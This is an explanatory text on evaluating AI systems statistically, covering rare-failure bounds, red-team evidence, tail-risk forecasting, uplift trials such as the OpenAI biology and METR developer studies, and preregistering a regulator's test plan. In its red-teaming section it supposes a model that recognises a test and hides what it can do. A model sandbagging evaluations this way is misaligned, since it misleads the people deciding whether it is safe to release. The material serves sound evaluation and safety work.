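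As in a fair recheck of the labels, the panel also has to label some reports on which the model and the staff agree, without knowing which they are. But the method cannot reveal urgent reports that both marked routine, so the regulator cannot use it to check whether serious misses stay within the ceiling. The regulator therefore needs the panel to label all 640 reports.

If experts have to score every response, as with written summaries, the evaluator can't use this method. The evaluator can still choose the 100 items from as many sources as possible, run the model several times if scoring the extra responses takes little work, or combine the experts' scores with those of a validated model judge. If the minimum detectable difference is still too large, the evaluator should publish the interval as an exploratory result and keep the current process until the experts can score more.

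## Sample size for rare failures

Suppose the model sorts the 640 held-out reports without marking any urgent one as routine. A model that makes this mistake on one report in 500 would still get the same result about 28% of the time. With 40,000 reports arriving each year, that model would miss about 80 urgent ones.

The regulator can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If failures are independent and each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

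(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without a particular adverse event. For 640 reports with no failures, the bound is about 0.47%, which would still allow 187 missed reports a year. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

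The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety work, describes how companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and warns that it can make them look more common than they are. If a drug was tested on only 300 patients, the limit is 1% however rare the side effect is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations, and that it is better to use everything already known about the risk. That is good advice for an analyst working alone, but the regulator and its supplier may disagree about what is already known, and they can agree on a bound without settling that.

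### Allowing for a few failures

To show that a rate is below 1%, the regulator needs 299 reports without a miss. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n reports is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299. If the plan allows one miss, the chance of seeing zero or one has to be at most 5%, which takes 473 reports. Allowing two takes 628. With 640 reports, the regulator can therefore accept two serious misses and still meet its 1% ceiling, because the upper bound is 0.98%. Three misses would raise it to 1.2%.

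A good model can easily have three misses by bad luck.

| Reports | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 640 | 2 | 97% | 86% | 38% |
| 1,950 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 81% |

In every row, a model exactly at the ceiling passes at most 5% of the time. The regulator has to choose one row in advance. If it instead stopped at 299 reports after no misses, but continued to 473 after one miss and to 628 after two, it would pass a model at the ceiling about 9% of the time.

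The regulator chose 640 reports to compare the model's average agreement with the staff's. That is also enough to test the model against the ceiling if it misses 0.2% of reports or fewer. But a model that misses 0.5%, which is half the ceiling and a twelfth of the staff's rate, would fail more often than not. The panel would have to label about three times as many reports to give that model an 80% chance of passing.

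The regulator could keep 640 for the first test and put 1,950 in the reserve set. Three to 11 misses on the first test would be inconclusive for the ceiling, since 12 or more would show that the rate is above 1%. The model that misses 0.5% would then have about an 88% chance of meeting the ceiling on one of the two tests. The chance of passing a model exactly at the ceiling would rise to about 9%, and the regulator would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

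### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful responses from a model. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean result it is

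((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model is about 14 times as likely to pass all of them if its true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all at 0.05% as at 0.1%, because a harm that rare would probably not appear in 520 prompts at either rate.

For a clean result to favour the safer hypothesis by a factor F, the test needs about 2 × ln(F)/p prompts. A factor of ten requires 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, and 46,049 at 0.01%. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest rate at which a test of a given size can be informative. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test and a factor of two as the least that counts as evidence, which makes the lowest rate about 1.4 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop asking for bigger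 benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The formula is sound, but the boundary depends on both of those choices. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, so a well-funded developer may be able to run more than Kaur's maximum. But a factor of two is weak evidence, since someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would still give the worse one a probability of one in three. By Kaur's calculation, a regulator that also starts from equal odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

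Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. Converted from Kaur's units into factors, the results for 520 prompts are:

| Higher of the two rates | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times, towards safer | 6.8 times, towards safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times, towards safer | 1.8 times, towards safer |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, towards safer | 1.5 times, towards riskier |
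| 0.01% | 1.03 times, towards safer | 1.9 times, towards riskier |

Kaur concludes that above a rate of about 0.13%, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one. The two results favour opposite hypotheses only up to about 0.27%. Above that, both favour the safer hypothesis, so the conclusion does not mean that finding no failures could outweigh a failure found elsewhere. At 1%, for example, the riskier hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the safer one predicts between two and three, so finding only one also favours the safer hypothesis.

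The comparison also applies only to claims about rates. If a developer claims that its model cannot produce a working recipe for a nerve agent, one reproducible recipe refutes the claim, no matter how many earlier prompts failed to produce one.

### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

Kaur's calculation assumes independent trials, but many safety benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. If the 520 prompts were ten variations on each of 52 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. A clean result at a rate of 1% would then favour the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 4 instead of 14.

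What counts as a trial can also be unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, although responses are what users receive.

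The medicines regulator draws its reports at random, so templates are not a problem. But a miss rate doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or all concern the same rare reaction. The panel should therefore read any misses it finds and check whether the model fails on similar reports from the archive.

The rule of three also assumes a fixed scoring rule, and its bound is too low if the scorer misses failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a scorer detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), so 299 trials with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about 1.25%.

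False alarms by the scorer matter even more when the plan allows only two failures. About 512 of the regulator's 640 reports should be routine. If the panel wrongly labelled 1% of those as urgent, a model that sorted every report correctly would appear to have about five serious misses and would usually fail. The regulator should have the apparent misses rechecked blind, mixed with reports on which the panel and the model agreed, before counting them.

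Kaur points out that an evaluator can also change the rule for what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline responses will find more failures, which may raise the rate enough for a feasible test to measure it, but the test will then measure a milder kind of failure.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. An attempt here is a whole campaign, because each prompt builds on the last. The evaluator must know both success rates, since a team that breaks 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Developers can estimate the success rate against dangerous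 models by giving the team a model known to have the dangerous ability, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and hides what it can do.

### Driving to safety

This problem arose with self-driving cars before it arose with language models. In 2013, road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles.

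Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about five centuries, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first figure. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that small count, 8.8 crashes, would be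 an 85% reduction. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026).

That is strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm on the roads they use, but it doesn't establish their death rate, because Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human figure. The human figure is also a poor baseline for city taxis, because it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it serves get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

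Waymo also gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, so the result does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. Waymo uses a separate safety case, which combines several kinds of evidence, to decide whether a software version is ready. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that mileage should be judged by how much it adds to developers' existing confidence. The post's author and colleagues consider this more realistic than starting from nothing, but they still found strong claims hard to prove.

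### Sampling more of the hard cases

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can test more of those cases and then reweight the results. Suppose a fifth of the regulator's reports are hard, perhaps because they are handwritten or mention several drugs. The model misses 2% of the hard reports and 0.125% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.125%, or 0.5%. If the regulator samples 640 reports, half from each group, and weights the two miss rates by 0.2 and 0.8, its estimate will be about as precise as one from 1,000 random reports.

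The gain is smaller when the aim is to show that the miss rate is below a ceiling. If the 320 easier reports contain no misses, their true miss rate could still be as high as 0.94% by the rule of three. Because easier reports make up 80% of all reports, they alone could add 0.75 percentage points to the overall miss rate, three quarters of the ceiling. The regulator would need other evidence that easier reports are almost never missed, such as a large earlier test, to gain more from this method.

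The weights also have to be right. The regulator can count how many of its reports are handwritten, but a developer testing for misuse usually doesn't know what share of future requests will come from skilled attackers. The developer can still find failures by concentrating on attacks, but can't use them to estimate the failure rate in real use.

### Counting less serious events

Less serious events are more common, so an evaluator can measure them sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags would still protect people in driverless cars. That would take 1.6 million miles without a reported crash by Kalra and Paddock's figures, less than 1% of the distance needed for deaths. Thomas (2016), replying in the same discussion, added that the cars would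 have to encounter the same conditions as human drivers, equally often.

The argument holds only if the share of crashes that are serious stays the same, and Waymo's figures suggest that it can change. About 3 of its 183 injury crashes (1.6%) were serious, compared with about 58 of the 1,024 expected from human drivers (5.7%). One reason may be that the mix of crashes changed. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

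Anyone who used the 82% fall in injury crashes to estimate the fall in serious ones would have guessed too low. With another system, the estimate could be too high. For example, training a chatbot to refuse crude requests for weapons advice might greatly reduce mild violations without making it any better at refusing the rare, carefully disguised request that could lead to a catastrophe.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

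Recording only whether each response was harmful doesn't show how close the model came to failing. To measure this, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would give a harmful response if asked that query repeatedly. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the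 ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line.

Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer should still add a margin, because underestimates are the dangerous errors here.

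Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same advice. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The method's main assumption is that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, though they expect the method to work beyond that. Ten queries determine the line, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk from unseen queries, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries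 to predict the other 70%. But the set consists of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. Unless all the paraphrases of a query fall on the same side of the split, success shows mainly that the method can predict responses to reworded versions of queries it has already measured. Besides rewording old queries, attackers watch what the model refuses and try something else, which changes the population that the forecast depends on.

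## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

So far the regulator has tested only the model's own labels. Suppose it now considers a smaller change: staff keep sorting the reports but see the model's label beside each one. The regulator can't predict the result from the model's score, because staff might overrule the model when it is wrong and reach 90%, ignore it, or stop reading carefully and repeat its mistakes. Nor can it predict the result from the archive, because staff sorted those reports without seeing a label.

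In tests for misuse, too, a model may answer hard biology questions correctly but be of little help to a novice, who may not know what to ask it or may fail to notice when it is wrong. In an uplift trial, researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to AI and compare the two halves' results. If participants chose their own group, the AI group might do better only because keener or more skilled people had joined it.

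### Setting up the comparison

The tools the control group may use depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. If the question is how much AI adds to what anyone can find online, the control group should have the internet. An employer should give the control group the tools that staff use now. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may want to give the control group an older model, because people already have that one and a control group with only the internet would exaggerate what the release adds.

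Participants know whether they have AI, but the people who score their work shouldn't know which participants had it. Similarly, the regulator's panel labels reports without seeing anyone else's labels.

Some people with access won't use the model, and some in the control group may use one secretly. Both usually shrink the measured difference. If the model adds 8 points for those who use it, and a quarter of the AI group never open it, the average gain is 6 points. The analyst should still compare people by assigned group, because those who chose to use the model are no longer a random sample. This comparison measures the effect of offering access, which is usually what an employer or developer controls.

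Dropout can also bias the result. If frustrated people leave the control group more often than the AI group, those who remain in the control group are unusually capable or patient, and the AI looks less useful than it is. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure keeps the groups intact, but then AI can appear to improve people's skills when it has only kept them from quitting.

### Why people count more than tasks

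Suppose the regulator shows the model's labels to 10 of its staff, withholds them from another 10, and has each person sort 100 reports. Some employees are better at sorting than others, so results from the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, and the 2,000 reports give about as much information as 336 independent ones.

| Staff | Reports each | Total reports | Minimum detectable difference |
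|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 11.7 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 5.9 |

Doubling the number of people in a trial makes its estimate a good deal more precise, whereas collecting ten times as many reports per person hardly improves it. Similarly, if a trial assigns whole clinics to use AI or not, adding clinics improves precision much more than adding reports within each clinic.

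The regulator could instead randomise reports, so that each employee sees the model's label on half of them. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, and a trial with 20 people sorting 2,000 reports could detect a difference of about 4.7 points. But staff may learn from the labels they see and sort the other reports better too, which would hide some of the benefit. With only 20 people in the trial, the average also may not apply to their colleagues if the model helps some people and distracts others.

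### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported an early uplift study with written tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with student-level knowledge. Within each group, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. The expert graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

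Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called neither gain statistically significant. It had compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 tests. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each test would have to meet a level of 0.1% instead of 5%. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

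Walsh (2024) reports that this correction was the critics' core objection. They had a good case, because total accuracy is the obvious measure of whether the model helped, and a single test needs no correction. But an analyst who chooses total accuracy after seeing the results can always find a reason for the choice. If OpenAI had named it as the primary outcome in advance, there would have been little dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that such corrections guard against false positives, and that in a test for danger a false negative may do much more harm.

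OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not find this analysis reassuring, because the study's participants worked alone for five hours, while real attackers could work together and take far longer. The threshold was also somewhat arbitrary, since in principle only a 10 meant success, and OpenAI said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

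OpenAI's study had 100 participants, so it could detect only very large effects. Cost and time limited the sample, and OpenAI also wanted to expose as few people as possible to information about biological threats.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead of written answers. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for dangerous work. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

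To keep the groups apart, the researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results, and banned homework on the tasks. In an exit survey, four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them.

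Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, with completion of three core tasks as the primary outcome. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. By then they had switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers of successes. They also lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended. They were still blinded when they made these changes, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group, which is the usual concern with late changes.

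Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### What nine successes can show

That interval is very wide. Given the controls' 6.6% success rate, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. Because five controls succeeded, the AI group would have needed 13 successes for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. "No significant difference" is therefore compatible with AI doubling the number of novices who succeed, which would matter a great deal if the work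 were dangerous.

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and about 150 participants would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. Forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also too high. The tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI. A larger pilot with real novices might have revealed this early enough for the researchers to allow more weeks or choose an easier primary outcome.

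The secondary results tend to favour the AI group. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This second comparison is at most suggestive, because it excludes people based on their attendance after randomisation and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. They also divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task misses all of its steps.

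After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They conclude that the average benefit was probably modest and that effects above 2.6 times are unlikely. Some benefit seems more likely than none, but the upper limit comes from an exploratory analysis that assumes the tasks have something in common. Even a twofold effect would be alarming if it applied to building a weapon.

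The result also depends on how the novices used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience on their own large projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one with equal probability. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work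 into more pieces.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI, although they could still use search engines, some of which rely on it. The researchers checked compliance with screen recordings, but the developers reported their own working times.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
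| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. The developers' own estimate is the most useful figure in the table for designing evaluations. They had just worked both with and without AI, yet they thought it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If an employer asks staff whether a tool saves time, their answers may therefore reflect only whether they like it.

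The slowdown was measured only in 16 developers who knew their projects extremely well, working on projects with high standards for new code. Someone new to a project might have gained from the same tools.

### When people refuse to work without AI

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

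METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts the first to two hours and makes no difference to the second, so it saves 40% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no saving. The comparison is fair for the tasks in the study, but it leaves out the tasks AI helps with most.

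Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more serious fault because the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. That seems right, since the gain on the missing tasks could be small or enormous.

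METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving every developer fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more would refuse to join, and differences between developers would again reduce statistical power.

The medicines regulator can avoid much of this by running its trial before staff get used to the model. Staff also can't choose which reports arrive, and if the regulator randomises reports and requires staff to sort every one, they can't save the difficult ones for days when the model is available.

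### A trial with 100,000 women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden studied a more established task and had far more participants. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) without AI, as is normal there. In the AI group, software called Transpara marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

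The trial's registry record, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), appeared on 9 April, three days before the first woman joined. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept up to 20% more of these cancers because AI would save so much reading. They calculated that they needed 100,000 women for at least 80% power, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

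The computer system randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. Laboratory tests of tissue then established who had cancer, so a radiologist's opinion of AI could have little effect on the diagnosis.

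Waiting two years for interval cancers could have left a dangerous system in use, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and the trial continued.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported screening results for all but 19 of the 105,934 women, whom they excluded. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. They did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. The software failed to process images from 342 women, so radiologists read them in the usual way, but the analysts kept these women in the AI group. Such failures make a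 non-inferiority trial easier to pass because they make the two groups more alike. Here they affected only 0.6% of the AI group.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion.

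AI passed narrowly. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and by the standard formula, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.20. Despite the trial's size, the result depended on only 175 interval cancers. The other results make it less likely that AI passed by luck. For example, screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

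The final result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reported a 12% lower count, but the confidence interval also includes an increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lång and colleagues also point out that the trial took place at one centre, with one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Although it included 100,000 women, the trial can't show how well a less experienced team would work with the software.

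### Trials and the pace of releases

| Trial | Start | Main result | AI tested | A newer version by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February 2025 | July 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | June 2025 | February 2026 | Mid-2025 models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MASAI | April 2021 | January 2026 | Transpara 1.7 | Transpara 2.1 |

New models were released during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, so they gave the AI group GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This kept the group's tools closer to what people outside the trial could use, but the result can't be attributed to any single model. Using the same models throughout would have made the result easier to interpret but even more out of date.

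Trials also take many hours of people's time. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours across all participants. The first METR trial needed only about 490 hours of work, which would cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. MASAI required less additional time because the women were coming for screening anyway and radiologists would have read their mammograms without the trial.

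A trial of an older model can still be useful, depending on what it found. If the model gave novices substantial help with something dangerous, later models probably will too. A finding of no help is weak evidence about a much more capable successor. A developer can compare the old and new models on the same automated tests. If the new model does no better, the trial's result is more likely to hold. If it does much better, the developer needs new evidence from people.

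*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). It also gave the highest score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. The study needed no new screening, but it can't show whether radiologists who saw the new scores would recall more healthy women.

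The regulator can get that kind of evidence by continuing to randomise after it adopts the model. It could hide the model's label on a random tenth of incoming reports and have the panel label a sample of those reports and a sample of the rest. The regulator would then already have a control group when the supplier releases a new version.

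## Writing and registering the plan

The regulator has settled its margin, ceiling on serious misses, held-out reports and sample size, but these decisions are scattered across minutes, emails and a few people's memories. The regulator writes them into one plan and registers it before the panel labels the first held-out report. Registering a plan means depositing a time-stamped copy that nobody can alter unnoticed. The plan is specific enough if two strangers, given the plan and the raw results, would reach the same verdict.

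### What goes into the plan

The plan starts with the decision to be made and the claims that decision depends on. It then has to identify the system more precisely than "the supplier's latest model". In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) asks for the exact version and the date of access. The paper's template also requires the prompts word for word, since small changes in wording can change the responses.

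Budgets also matter, because a model allowed to write longer answers, reason for longer or retry more often than another may win for that reason alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record how much reasoning the model may do, which company is serving it, and whether its safeguards are on. Published results seldom include these details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

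The rule for refusals and unusable answers is easy to forget. Suppose the model returns no usable label on 20 of the 640 reports and agrees with the panel on 533 of the others. Its score is 86% if the analyst leaves out those 20 reports and 83% if the analyst counts them as errors, a difference of more than half the regulator's margin. In tests for dangerous abilities, a refusal is a good result when the test measures how often a released model causes harm, but not when it measures what the model is able to do.

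The plan should disclose what the evaluators already know. Staff have labelled the held-out reports, so the plan has to state who has seen those labels. Vaccaro also wants the plan to describe the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried. Trying fifteen prompts is normal, but readers should know if the registered prompt is the one that gave the desired result.

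The regulator attaches its analysis code to the plan and first runs it on invented labels. The test run takes an afternoon and exposes gaps that are hard to see in prose, such as a missing rule for reports with two labels.

### The regulator's registration

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the model, instead of staff, gives every incoming report its first label |
| Claims | (1) The model's agreement with the panel is at most 5 points below the staff's. (2) Serious misses (urgent reports sorted as routine) make up less than 1% of all reports |
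| System | One model version, given by its full identifier, at the temperature planned for daily use. One run per report. Instructions attached word for word. No web access or other tools |
| Earlier work | The team tried 20 sets of instructions on the 500 development reports. Nobody has run the model on the held-out reports |
| Items | 640 held-out reports drawn at random, 480 from health professionals and 160 from patients, as they looked on arrival. Hash of the files attached |
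| Scoring | Two experts label each report independently and a third settles disagreements. The custodian seals the labels before the run. Experts recheck apparent serious misses blind, mixed with reports on which the panel and the model agreed |
| Exclusions | Only files that will not open, which the custodian replaces before the run |
| No usable label | One repeat. After that, the report counts as a disagreement but not as a serious miss, because staff would sort it in practice. The model fails if this happens on more than 32 reports |
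| Sample size | 640, for 80% power if the model and staff are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 20% of reports |
| Stopping rule | The custodian scores all 640 together and releases no partial results |
| Analysis | Paired difference in agreement with a 95% confidence interval, and a count of serious misses. Code attached |
| Pass | The interval lies wholly above −5 points and there are at most 2 serious misses. The model takes over the sorting |
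| Fail | The interval lies wholly below −5 points, or there are 12 or more serious misses. The regulator rejects this version |
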